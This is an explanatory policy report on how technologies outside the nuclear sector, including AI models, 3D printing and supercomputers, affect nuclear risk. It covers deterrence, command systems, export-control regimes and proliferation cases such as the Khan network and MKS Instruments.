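# Nuclear risk from dual-use technologies outside the nuclear sector, including AI

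## Nuclear risk and the technologies that affect it from outside

Nuclear risk is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, on purpose or by mistake, or that more states or groups acquire one. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and nobody has exploded one in war since 1945. Governments run the arsenals, and inspectors watch many of the world's reactors and enrichment plants. But companies with no nuclear business make, operate or fund much of the technology that affects the risk. They include makers of machine tools and computer chips, satellite operators, drone builders, AI laboratories, banks and investors. Most people at these companies have little reason to think about nuclear weapons, but their decisions can still affect the risk. Knowing what a nuclear force has to do, and what a country needs for its first bomb, helps explain how.

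### What deterrence asks of a nuclear force

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the consequences would be unacceptable. A nuclear force deters only if enough of it would survive a first strike to hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, a non-profit in Washington), Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) credit the strategist Albert Wohlstetter with changing American policy in the 1950s by asking how exposed the country's nuclear forces were to a Soviet first strike, when others worried about its cities. An exposed force endangers both sides. If a missile carries ten warheads and sits in a known place, one or two incoming weapons might destroy all ten, so each side could gain by shooting first and knows that the other could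 too.

Nuclear forces must be reliably controlled as well as able to survive an attack. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, sets the rule known in the field as "always/never": a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The two requirements conflict, because any lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also jam when a real order arrives. One part of the "never" requirement is that in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. That limit applies only to hardware, and a president who gave a valid launch order because a screen showed missiles that were not there would break neither requirement.

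Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) helps guard against that. It consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links through which leaders receive warning, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists five functions of the US system: monitoring the situation, supporting planning, supporting decisions, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the US system involves 250 separate ground, air and space systems, and a forecast that running and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

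The response to an attack would follow roughly this sequence. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes. Ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight, and the warning system compares the two sets of data, because sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to make the same mistake. The president hears the assessment and decides how to respond. The order then travels by satellite, aircraft, cable or telephone line to silos, bombers and submarines. All of this has to happen before the missile arrives, which takes less than thirty minutes for an intercontinental missile, and Cortino and Murphy expect manoeuvring hypersonic missiles to leave less time. They also note that the communications run partly over commercial infrastructure. Much less is publicly known about the equivalent Russian and Chinese systems.

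### Why material is the main barrier to a first bomb

A country without nuclear weapons has a different problem, which is getting the weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for a bomb's core. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American think tank, judged this to be the major technical barrier, and Shaw and colleagues (2025) agree. Carnegie judged that most states could already design an early-generation bomb, and pointed out that several college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. A reliable military weapon, however, requires a technical team with special facilities.

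Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. Enrichment is the slow process of separating the two, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. A 1,000-megawatt civilian reactor typically uses 100,000 or more of these units a year, many times the total needed for a single bomb. A plant too small to interest any power company could therefore still supply a small weapons programme, and it would be easier to hide than a commercial one.

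Stealing or buying fissile material would avoid the work of producing it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. Much of this is in weapons or available for them. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a scientific assessment by the US National Academies, counts 22 countries with such material and warns that stocks of separated plutonium are growing, although stored highly enriched uranium has declined.

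As a rough rule, equipment or knowledge from outside the nuclear sector helps a would-be bomb-maker far more if it makes fissile material easier to obtain than if it improves the bomb's design.

### What "dual" means

The literature uses "dual" for several things, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

In trade law, dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the European Union's summary of its regulation, lists categories ranging from nuclear equipment to electronics, computers, lasers and navigation. Exporters need a government licence to send listed items abroad, a requirement known as an export control. A catch-all control extends this requirement to unlisted items meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

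Nuclear strategists use "dual use" in a different sense. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, applies the term to military assets that support both nuclear and non-nuclear operations, whether or not they have civilian uses. The American AEHF communications satellites, for example, carry messages for both kinds of force. "Shared system" is a better name for such assets because it avoids confusion between the two senses of "dual use".

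A dual-capable system is a weapon, such as a bomber or missile, that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A strategic bomber may be dual-capable without having any civilian use, while a precision machine tool is dual-use but carries no warhead. A commercial satellite network would be both dual-use and shared if it sold internet access to households and also relayed traffic for nuclear and conventional forces.

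Shared systems are part of a wider condition called entanglement. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) uses the term to cover weapons that can carry either nuclear or non-nuclear warheads, nuclear and non-nuclear forces located together, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces and their command systems. Some entanglement is deliberate, and some results from saving money. The Russian contributors explain that Moscow keeps strategic submarines and bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft for economic and administrative reasons, and that a strike on the ordinary forces might accidentally destroy the strategic ones.

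### Three routes and three points of decision

Technology from outside the nuclear sector can raise nuclear risk by three routes.

A technology from outside the nuclear sector can help someone build a nuclear weapon. The main barrier is obtaining fissile material, so such help is mostly with enriching uranium or making plutonium, though a weapons programme also needs missiles, electronics and money.

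Technologies from outside the nuclear sector can expose or entangle nuclear forces that already exist. Ukraine showed in June 2025 that cheap drones can reach parked bombers, and *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) opens with that attack. Entanglement works less directly. Suppose Russia, losing a conventional missile campaign in Europe, attacks the American early-warning system because it also guides missile defences. Washington might think Russia is preparing a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", a form of inadvertent escalation, which is a move towards nuclear use that results from an action not meant to cause it.

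Kroenig and Massa dispute this argument in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* They argue that it rests on a false "use it or lose it" logic, that states have often used dual-capable systems without setting off a nuclear war, and that such systems may even strengthen deterrence. The record so far supports them, but it contains no large conventional war between two major nuclear powers, which is the case Acton worries about.

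The remaining way these technologies can raise nuclear risk is by affecting the information and time leaders have to make decisions. Faster missiles leave them fewer minutes to decide. A forged video, or a confident summary written by software from bad data, can mislead a president even when every nuclear system works perfectly. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that software can have this effect without being part of NC3. An intelligence tool bought for ordinary military work can shape an assessment that is later used in nuclear planning, and the people deciding may not know that AI was involved.

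These routes overlap. Blinding a warning satellite exposes a force and also changes what its leaders can see.

People outside the nuclear sector make choices that affect nuclear risk at three points: when a company or laboratory develops a technology, when someone finances it or handles the payment, and when someone buys it. The distinction matters because the people at each point know different things. A developer understands the product but often doesn't know who will end up with it. A bank sees names and amounts but not the technology itself. A buyer knows what the technology is for but may know little about how it fails. The table gives an example for each combination.

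| | Development | Financing | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helping to build a weapon** | A laboratory releases an AI system able to help plan clandestine uranium enrichment | A bank handles a payment for a front company in an illicit nuclear trade network | A weapons programme orders equipment through a front company, and the exporter checks (or fails to check) the end-user |
| **Exposing or entangling forces** | A company makes cheap drones that can reach parked bombers | Hypothetical: investors fund a satellite company whose images reveal mobile missiles | A defence ministry buys a few satellites to serve nuclear and conventional forces together |
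| **Changing information or time** | A company builds a language model that writes polished briefings from unreliable data | Hypothetical: investors push a start-up to sell military analysis software before anyone has tested it under crisis conditions | A defence ministry buys an intelligence tool whose output reaches nuclear planners |

The evidence is thinnest for financing. Shaw and colleagues describe how illicit nuclear traders use front companies, forged documents and laundered money within ordinary trade and financial systems, and this evidence supports the bank entry. The two hypothetical entries only illustrate where an investor would face a choice.

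Procurement of shared satellites is much better documented. Acton found that the Pentagon had little interest in rethinking its reliance on a small number of highly capable shared assets, and said that the bureaucracy tended to overlook the risk of inadvertent escalation. He proposed making one senior official responsible for weighing that risk in both acquisitions and war plans. He acknowledged that the better purchase was not obvious, because satellites reserved for nuclear use and large numbers of simpler satellites each have drawbacks.

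### From government projects to commercial markets

During the Cold War, governments ordered and paid for most of the non-nuclear technology that affected nuclear risk, so they could at least ask their own contractors how a new technology might change the nuclear balance. Cortino and Murphy describe a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic, which the United States and Canada completed in 1957 to watch for Soviet bombers, and an air-defence system of the same period that ran on one of the first computer networks. The US Air Force launched its own missile-warning satellites in the 1970s.

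In the 1990s governments operated fewer than 500 satellites; by late 2025 one company, Elon Musk's SpaceX, had more than 8,000 in orbit, according to Shaw and colleagues. Cheaper launches explain a good part of this growth. By their figures, in constant 2021 dollars, lifting a kilogram to low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle in 1981, $8,100 on an Atlas V in 2002, $2,600 on a Falcon 9 in 2010 and $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy in 2018.

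The satellite comparison makes the commercial sector look slightly stronger than it is, because it leaves out the commercial satellites of the 1990s and counts thousands of small internet relays as equal to large military spacecraft built to withstand attack. The American satellites that would detect a missile launch still belong to the Space Force. Governments also remain in the market, and the US government increasingly buys Starshield, SpaceX's defence product. But NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* notes that market forces and business now dominate innovation, which governments once drove.

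International talks have not adapted to this. Wan observes in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk* that diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space in separate forums, which have little contact with one another and give companies little chance to take part, although SpaceX has already played a role in the war in Ukraine.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative study

The broadest study of these technologies together is the November 2025 NTI study by Shaw and colleagues. They interviewed 32 people, including a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, a pioneer of modern cryptography and the writer Cory Doctorow. They asked what dangers and opportunities arise when new technologies combine, who is paying attention, and what governments and others should invest in. The study concentrates on how an adversary could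 use commercial technology against a nuclear force and the people who run it, and leaves aside the familiar question of whether AI might come to control nuclear weapons.

The interviewees' answers fell under three risks. The first is that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable in new ways. The interviewees focused more on personnel than on missiles, noting that phones, apps and data brokers can help an enemy identify launch officers and then deceive, harass or distract them in large numbers. The second is that crowded commercial orbits and non-nuclear weapons able to strike nuclear targets are opening new pathways to nuclear use. The third is that proliferation and nuclear terrorism may become easier, above all if AI and advanced manufacturing simplify secret enrichment, although the interviewees also emphasised how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise.

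These technologies also offer three opportunities. More sensors and better analysis could make warning of an attack more reliable, for instance by having several distinct AI models vote, so that one model's error does not cause a false alarm. Deterrent forces could become more resilient if large constellations replaced a few vulnerable satellites, and states could have less reason to enter an arms race. The technologies could also improve arms control and the search for illicit programmes. In an earlier project with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, NTI applied machine learning to more than 4 million records and found 50 new leads.

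The study measures none of this. It reports a range of opinion, states that it is "not a consensus product", and gives no probabilities. It attributes views to "several" or "multiple" interviewees, but seldom gives the number and almost never identifies who disagreed. Most of the 32 interviewees work or worked at American institutions. They include NTI's chief executive, its vice chair, and a venture investor who helped pay for the study, which recommends that Congress create new incentives for partnership with private technology companies. The report discloses these ties, but they are still a reason to treat its list as informed worries and hopes rather than a ranking of dangers.

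Its best-known claim concerns the "human in the loop", the rule that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Shaw and colleagues argue that the rule may be "necessary but insufficient", because the same technologies can corrupt the information that person relies on; several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". The rule would be met, for example, even if a forgery deceived the president. This argument is stronger than most of the findings because it does not depend on a forecast. Shanahan, who was not among the interviewees, reached much the same view from his military experience. Interviews cannot establish how likely such a deception is to succeed when officers have other sensors to check and sometimes days to think.

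## Industrial goods that can serve a weapons programme, and how exports are controlled

A state that cannot steal or buy fissile material has to build a plant to make it, and much of the equipment and material for that plant comes from firms that have never done nuclear work. Enrichment requires accurate machining, good vacuum, strong metals or fibres, and dependable electronics. Aircraft makers, chip plants and chemical works need many of the same things and buy far more of them. A producer of carbon fibre or vacuum pumps might therefore fill orders for decades without encountering a customer from a weapons programme, and an order from such a customer may look much like any other.

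Governments began controlling exports of nuclear material, reactors and enrichment machinery in the 1970s. They did not agree a common list of industrial goods to control until 1992, after Iraq had bought such goods for its nuclear weapons programme.

### From the treaty to the lists

The oldest rule is Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and binds every party (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A party may not supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing weapons-usable material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The article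 would therefore allow the sale of a whole enrichment plant if inspectors could account for the uranium in it.

The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared". Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what the phrase meant. The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, keeps a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement. Its decisions have no status in international law, but each member declares that it will apply them through its own legislation.

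Even a complete trigger list would leave out design information and dual-use goods, because Article III.2 does not cover them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) acknowledges this limit in its *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair* (2026). The NSG grew out of meetings that seven governments held in London in 1975, after India's nuclear test in 1974 had shown that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. It now has 48 member governments and two sets of guidelines.

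Part 1, published in 1978, covers nuclear items and related technology. Since 1992 members have agreed to supply these to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 members exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, from this rule, allowing sales to its civilian sites under inspection.

Part 2 is the part that affects ordinary industry. According to the group's history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), members wrote it partly because an NPT party had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items on the trigger list. The history doesn't name the country, but it was Iraq. The trigger list gives examples that governments have room to interpret, while the dual-use list is definitive. Its entries are narrow and technical, and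 cover only goods that members consider both "significant" and "controllable".

In a 2026 backgrounder, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe two other groups of suppliers, neither of which was set up by treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, covers missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and related dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods.

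United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds all states. It requires them to "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls over related materials. But it has no control list of its own and leaves each state to decide which measures are appropriate. The detailed lists come from groups to which most countries do not belong.

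| Instrument | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NPT Article III.2 (1970) | Nuclear material, and equipment especially designed or prepared for it | Binds parties to the treaty |
| Zangger Committee (1971) | A list that interprets Article III.2 | Voluntary |
| NSG Part 1 (1978) | Nuclear items and related technology | Voluntary |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles, drones and related dual-use goods | Voluntary |
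| NSG Part 2 (1992) | Nuclear-related dual-use goods, software and technology | Voluntary |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | Voluntary |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Domestic controls on weapons and related materials | Binds all states |
| National export law | Goods on the state's own list, and usually a catch-all | Binds exporters |

An exporter deals only with the last row of the table. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licences, so its voluntary guidelines have force only where a government has written them into law.

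All these groups work by consensus, so one member can block a change, and even uncontroversial changes are slow. The NSG's full review of its lists, which produced 54 amendments, lasted from 2010 to 2013. Publication adds further delay. According to a Nuclear Suppliers Group presentation (2026), the group posts agreed changes on its website each year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every third year, and each government chooses which of the two to act on. The changes from the 2023 meeting appeared in the IAEA's document on 21 April 2026, so a manufacturer in a country that waits for the official text could have followed the old list for almost three years.

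### One instrument's path to a licence

Many industries use pressure transducers, which convert pressure readings into electrical signals. Enrichment plants use them too, so governments control exports of some models.

The manufacturer first classifies the product by comparing its specifications with the published control list. The American list covers such instruments under entry 2B230, which Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) identifies as the one that applied in the MKS case below. Entries of this kind usually set a performance threshold. For example, a list might control only gauges accurate to within half a percent (an invented figure). The advantage is that an engineer can classify a product from its data sheet without guessing the buyer's intentions at this stage, and sellers of ordinary gauges can get on with their business.

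Control thresholds do not mark a sharp change in how useful a product is to a weapons programme. A gauge accurate to 0.6 percent may be nearly as useful as one accurate to 0.5 percent, yet it can leave the country without a licence, and the government may never learn of the sale. Tightening the rule to cover it would also restrict much harmless trade and leave other goods just outside the new limit. Thresholds also become outdated as industry improves its products and once-rare performance becomes common. At its 2025 meeting, the NSG changed the temperature range in its entry for turboexpanders, a type of gas turbine, because the old range did not match the machines' actual operating temperatures.

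Whatever the classification, the manufacturer has to find out who will install the instrument, where, and for what purpose. If a customer cannot explain the order, or wants far more than its business could use, the manufacturer has a reason to stop. The manufacturer is often better placed than any official to notice these signs, because it knows what a normal order looks like.

If the gauge falls below the threshold, the catch-all control still applies when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the gauge may serve a weapons programme. The NSG added such a rule to its guidelines in 2004. It is the main safeguard for goods just below the threshold, but it depends on what the exporter knows, and a firm that asks few questions may never learn enough to trigger it.

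When a company applies for an export licence, the government can check the customer's name against intelligence and other countries' refusals. NSG members notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and have agreed not to approve a similar sale without first consulting the government that refused. A buyer turned down in one member country should therefore have trouble placing the same order in another. Refusals are rare. The NSG says that few NPT parties have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

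Officials may visit the customer after delivery to see whether the instrument is where the licence says it should be. This is the only step that physically checks whether the paperwork is accurate, but it requires staff and usually the host government's cooperation, so it can cover only some shipments.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later ran an international network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering.

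The company said it had thought the parts were for oil and gas equipment, and Malaysian police cleared it of wrongdoing in 2004. Its claim is believable, because a machinist can follow a drawing without knowing what the finished machine does. Other suppliers knew far more. The Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, who had advised the Malaysian factory on the work, knew enough to stop the order but had no wish to do so. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted him, his brother and his father of helping the network.

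The customer check failed because the company accepted a plausible story about the end use. The larger gap was in Malaysia's export controls. The country was outside the NSG and had no comprehensive law on strategic exports, so no official had to consider whether the parts should leave, and even a perfect NSG list would not have affected this order.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, within months of the affair becoming public. President George W. Bush had proposed such a resolution in September 2003, before the ship was stopped, so the exposure of the Khan network strengthened a case he had already made. The NSG also adopted its catch-all rule in 2004. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the resolution required it to adopt controls. Governments also changed how they look for such trade. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence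 and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit the network's exposure with prompting new ways of combining trade and shipping data.

### MKS Instruments

The MKS case is more troubling in one respect, because the goods were on the list, the seller applied for licences, and the US government issued them.

MKS Instruments, of Andover, Massachusetts, makes pressure transducers and sold them in China through a subsidiary in Shanghai. In May 2012 American agents arrested the subsidiary's sales manager, Qiang Hu, during a visit to Massachusetts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012), the complaint alleged that since 2007 he and others had used fraudulently obtained licences to send thousands of transducers, worth millions of dollars, to unauthorised users. Hu pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 34 months in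 prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues American export licences, recorded the sentence in its *Order Denying Export Privileges* and barred him from exporting for ten years.

Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, supplied 1,185 MKS pressure transducers to Iran between 2009 and 2011, according to the US Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. Evidence at his sentencing in January 2016 established that he knew they were for Kalaye Electric, the company responsible for Iran's centrifuges. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* cites a published photograph of Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, standing beside MKS transducers in the enrichment plant at Natanz.

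Employees in the Shanghai office of MKS, the supplier, knew that the customer information was false. According to the Wisconsin Project, headquarters "unwittingly" passed it on when applying for licences, and prosecutors said that MKS was not a target of the investigation and had cooperated. The goods were correctly classified and the licence requirement was applied, but the end-user check failed. The government's review did not catch the deception because officials were examining the same false names.

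China's regulations on nuclear dual-use exports date to the 1990s, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), by the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *Chinese citizen's involvement in the supply of MKS pressure transducers to Iran* (2014), Stewart, Stricker and Albright therefore called on Beijing to enforce the law and stop such goods from reaching Iran.

The documented consequences fell on individuals, and it is harder to say what changed in the system. MKS's *Export Notice* now restricts resale and transfer even within a single country, the stage at which the Shanghai diversions began, but the company may have adopted that term for other reasons. American regulators do sometimes hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary's actions. The Loadstar's *US CBP tightens import rules* reports a $1.5 million settlement with the German engineering group Exyte over transfers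 by its Shanghai subsidiary to a chip-maker.

A company's own safeguards are usually called an internal compliance programme. Somebody has to classify products, screen customers, keep records and train staff, and must have the authority to stop a sale. The NSG and the Wassenaar Arrangement both revised their guidance on such programmes in 2025. Following the guidance is voluntary, but companies must comply with the licensing law behind it. The MKS case suggests judging a programme partly by whether anyone outside the sales office confirms that the customer is real, since even an honest salesman is a weak check on his own buyer.

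### Do controls delay programmes, or teach them?

The same cases support arguments both for and against export controls. Supporters say that controls delay a weapons programme. Critics reply that a determined state will learn to make the restricted goods itself, and that suppliers will then have no leverage over it.

Iraq is good evidence for the critics, because controls on finished nuclear equipment did push it towards making its own. But it still needed foreign industrial goods to do so, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) responded by controlling those as well. Controlling goods further back in the supply chain leaves a weapons programme more work to do at home, but it also brings the rules closer to ordinary commerce, where controls cost more and are less effective.

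Iran's purchases of transducers are evidence both for and against the value of export controls. Cheng had been selling Chinese-made parts to his Iranian customer since 2005, according to the Wisconsin Project, but in 2009 the customer asked specifically for higher-quality transducers from MKS or a British manufacturer. Cheng then ordered more than a thousand, for over $1.8 million. The substitutes that were easier to get were evidently not good enough, so the controls covered something the programme really wanted, but they did not stop Iran from getting it. Without the controls, Iran might have obtained the transducers sooner or in larger numbers, though there is no way to test this.

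Allison and Herzog expect the critics' argument to grow stronger. They argue that commercial improvements in 3D printing, machine tools and design software will make would-be proliferators steadily better at making fuel-cycle equipment themselves. Montgomery, a sceptic they discuss, doubts that states will find such tools easy to absorb. The historical record supports him, since complexity, unwritten know-how and weak institutions slowed earlier nuclear programmes even when the hardware was available. Allison and Herzog predict that general-purpose AI will be different, because many countries already have people who can use it and it may supply some of the missing know-how.

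Export controls can push a country to make restricted parts itself, but learning to do so takes time, money and failed attempts, which account for much of the delay that controls cause. The delay is probably longest for a country with little precision industry at the start of its programme, and shortest for one that has already mastered the work. Controls can also help without causing delay, because a suspicious order can reveal that a programme exists. However, they do not account for the small number of nuclear states, since most countries have never tried to build a bomb.

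Export controls also burden countries that are not seeking nuclear weapons. Governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have complained that it imposes rules they had no part in making and may keep useful technology from them. The group says it understands the concern but denies that it aims to withhold technology. Its members refuse only a small share of export applications, which partly supports the denial, but the refusal rate leaves out sales that cautious companies never pursued.

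### The regimes in 2026

The supplier groups expanded through the 2000s and 2010s, and even former sceptics such as India and Mexico joined one or more of them. Since 2022, their difficulties have come mainly from Russia, which belongs to the NSG, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Bromley and Maletta say Russia has used its position to veto new entries on these groups' control lists. SIPRI reported at the time that in 2023 all three had difficulty agreeing even on public statements and the appointment of chairs.

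Other governments have responded to the veto by adopting controls themselves. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and other goods to the EU's control list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that Russia had blocked these additions in the multilateral groups. The EU's changes took effect on 15 November 2025, and Britain scheduled similar ones for 16 December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). These controls apply only in the countries that adopt them, so a company elsewhere can still sell the same goods freely.

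The United States has also pulled back from the common system. It helped found the NSG, the missile regime and Wassenaar, and was their leading member until recently. Bromley and Maletta note that in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. The United States has since used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China, while China has used its own to retaliate against the United States and to put pressure on Japan. Bromley and Maletta worry that controls used this way lose their legitimacy as a means of stopping proliferation, because that legitimacy depends on the controls applying to every destination for reasons that suppliers share.

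*Export Controls Beyond Security*, an issue brief, says the export control regimes are already losing practical relevance. It discusses a proposal known as "Wassenaar minus one", under which the other members would continue without the state that obstructs them.

That judgement seems too harsh for the nuclear lists. The NSG changed its control lists after its meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the Zangger Committee revised its list in November 2025. The following month, Wassenaar updated entries for lasers and imaging sensors and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. SIPRI's summary of its findings for 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports no significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments. However, adjusting an old entry is easier than adding a new technology over a member's objection, and the lists most need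 additions that cover new technologies.

China is the largest industrial power outside most of this system. It has belonged to the NSG since 2004 but not to the missile regime or Wassenaar, and Bromley and Maletta suggest that members reconsider its applications to those two groups. However, a diplomatic source in Vienna told The Star (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026) that China had never applied to Wassenaar. If it did, every member would have to agree, and the newspaper thinks the United States and Japan might strongly oppose it. Without China, Wassenaar's list leaves out a growing share of the advanced goods it exists to control.

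## Computing, software and AI models as help to a weapons programme

Export controls were developed for physical goods. Officials can inspect a pressure gauge at the border or visit its buyer later. Design files, remote computing and know-how are harder to check this way. A sender can send a design file to many countries at once and keep the original. A customer who rents time on a computer abroad receives only the results of a calculation, and an engineer who changes jobs takes along know-how that customs forms don't record.

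The suppliers' lists cover software and technology as well as goods, and American and European rules both treat emailing a controlled drawing abroad as an export. Published information is exempt, because controlling it would mean licensing much of ordinary science. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also advised in 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not in itself an export. A licence requirement works only if a company knows it is sending something. Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, warn that nuclear companies pass growing amounts of data through AI systems, even for office work, and that some of it may be export-controlled. Such data could leave the country without anyone deciding to export it.

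### Supercomputers and weapons design

The designers of the first bombs worked with desk calculators and punched-card machines, so a state seeking its first weapon does not need a supercomputer. Computing matters more to states that already have an arsenal. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work and whether a replacement part would affect their performance.

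A simulation also needs real data to check it against. The United States has records from more than a thousand nuclear tests and China from 45, while a newcomer has none and would get less out of the same computer. Allison and Herzog still worry about newcomers, because many modelling tools are now open source or sold commercially, and simulation can replace some of the experiments that outsiders might notice.

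AI may speed up this work too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting held in February 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists. Participants said AI could automate parts of weapons research on simulated explosions, ageing and safety, because so much data has accumulated in these areas. They thought this less risky than using AI to support decisions, but they were thinking of existing arsenals.

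The US government has tried to keep American processors out of Chinese weapons work. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which names organisations that American suppliers need a licence to serve. The department believed that two of the university's supercomputers, built with American processors, were used for "nuclear explosive activities". The listing prevented Intel from supplying chips for an upgrade to one of them, so Chinese engineers used a domestic chip instead. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, with Chinese-designed processors, became the fastest in the world. In April 2021 the department listed seven more Chinese supercomputing bodies, including chip designers, citing military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction.

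The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, has been on the list since 1997. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that it had nevertheless obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The newspaper also found at least 34 papers from the previous decade in which the laboratory's researchers mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts thought that at least seven of these papers described work that could help maintain a stockpile. This doesn't prove that the chips ran warhead calculations, since the academy also does a good deal of other research, but it does show that a ban on one customer achieves little when the product is a commodity. Chips of this kind were on open sale in China, and a laboratory needs so few that the manufacturer would never notice the purchase.

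### What 3D printing might change

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds a part in layers from a digital file. Allison and Herzog think a weapons programme might be able to print its centrifuge parts. If so, it would have less need for the large industrial sites that can reveal it, and the sensitive export would be the file rather than the part.

3D printing cannot produce fissile material, and printing metal parts requires suitable powder and a good industrial machine, which suppliers can control. The United States added some metal printers to its export control list in September 2024. Printed metal can also contain tiny pores and internal stresses, so manufacturers usually treat, machine and inspect a part after printing it. Aerospace companies may spend years certifying a printed component and the process used to make it. A secret programme does not need certification, but it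 needs much the same confidence in its parts. Without skilled people, it will discover defective parts when its machines break.

Allison and Herzog assume in their most cautious scenario that technologies of this sort double in capability every three years, and they cite a European Patent Office study of 3D-printing patents. Patents are a fair measure of inventive activity but provide little evidence of whether anyone can print a working centrifuge. For now, the most likely beneficiary is a state that already has engineers and uranium and wants to avoid buying a particular machine or part.

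### What AI models might change

Allison and Herzog think general-purpose AI could supply much of the tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how) whose absence slowed earlier programmes. A language model can try to answer follow-up questions and suggest why the last attempt failed, which a manual cannot do. They also expect AI companies to provide this help unintentionally. A model trained to do mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning for paying customers acquires skills that are also useful for weapons work, even though nobody would pay for a model built for weapons.

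They link this to concealment. If a programme needs fewer specialists and foreign suppliers, intelligence agencies have fewer people and orders to notice. Shaw and colleagues likewise say that new technology is undermining old assumptions, including confidence that secret weapons programmes can be found.

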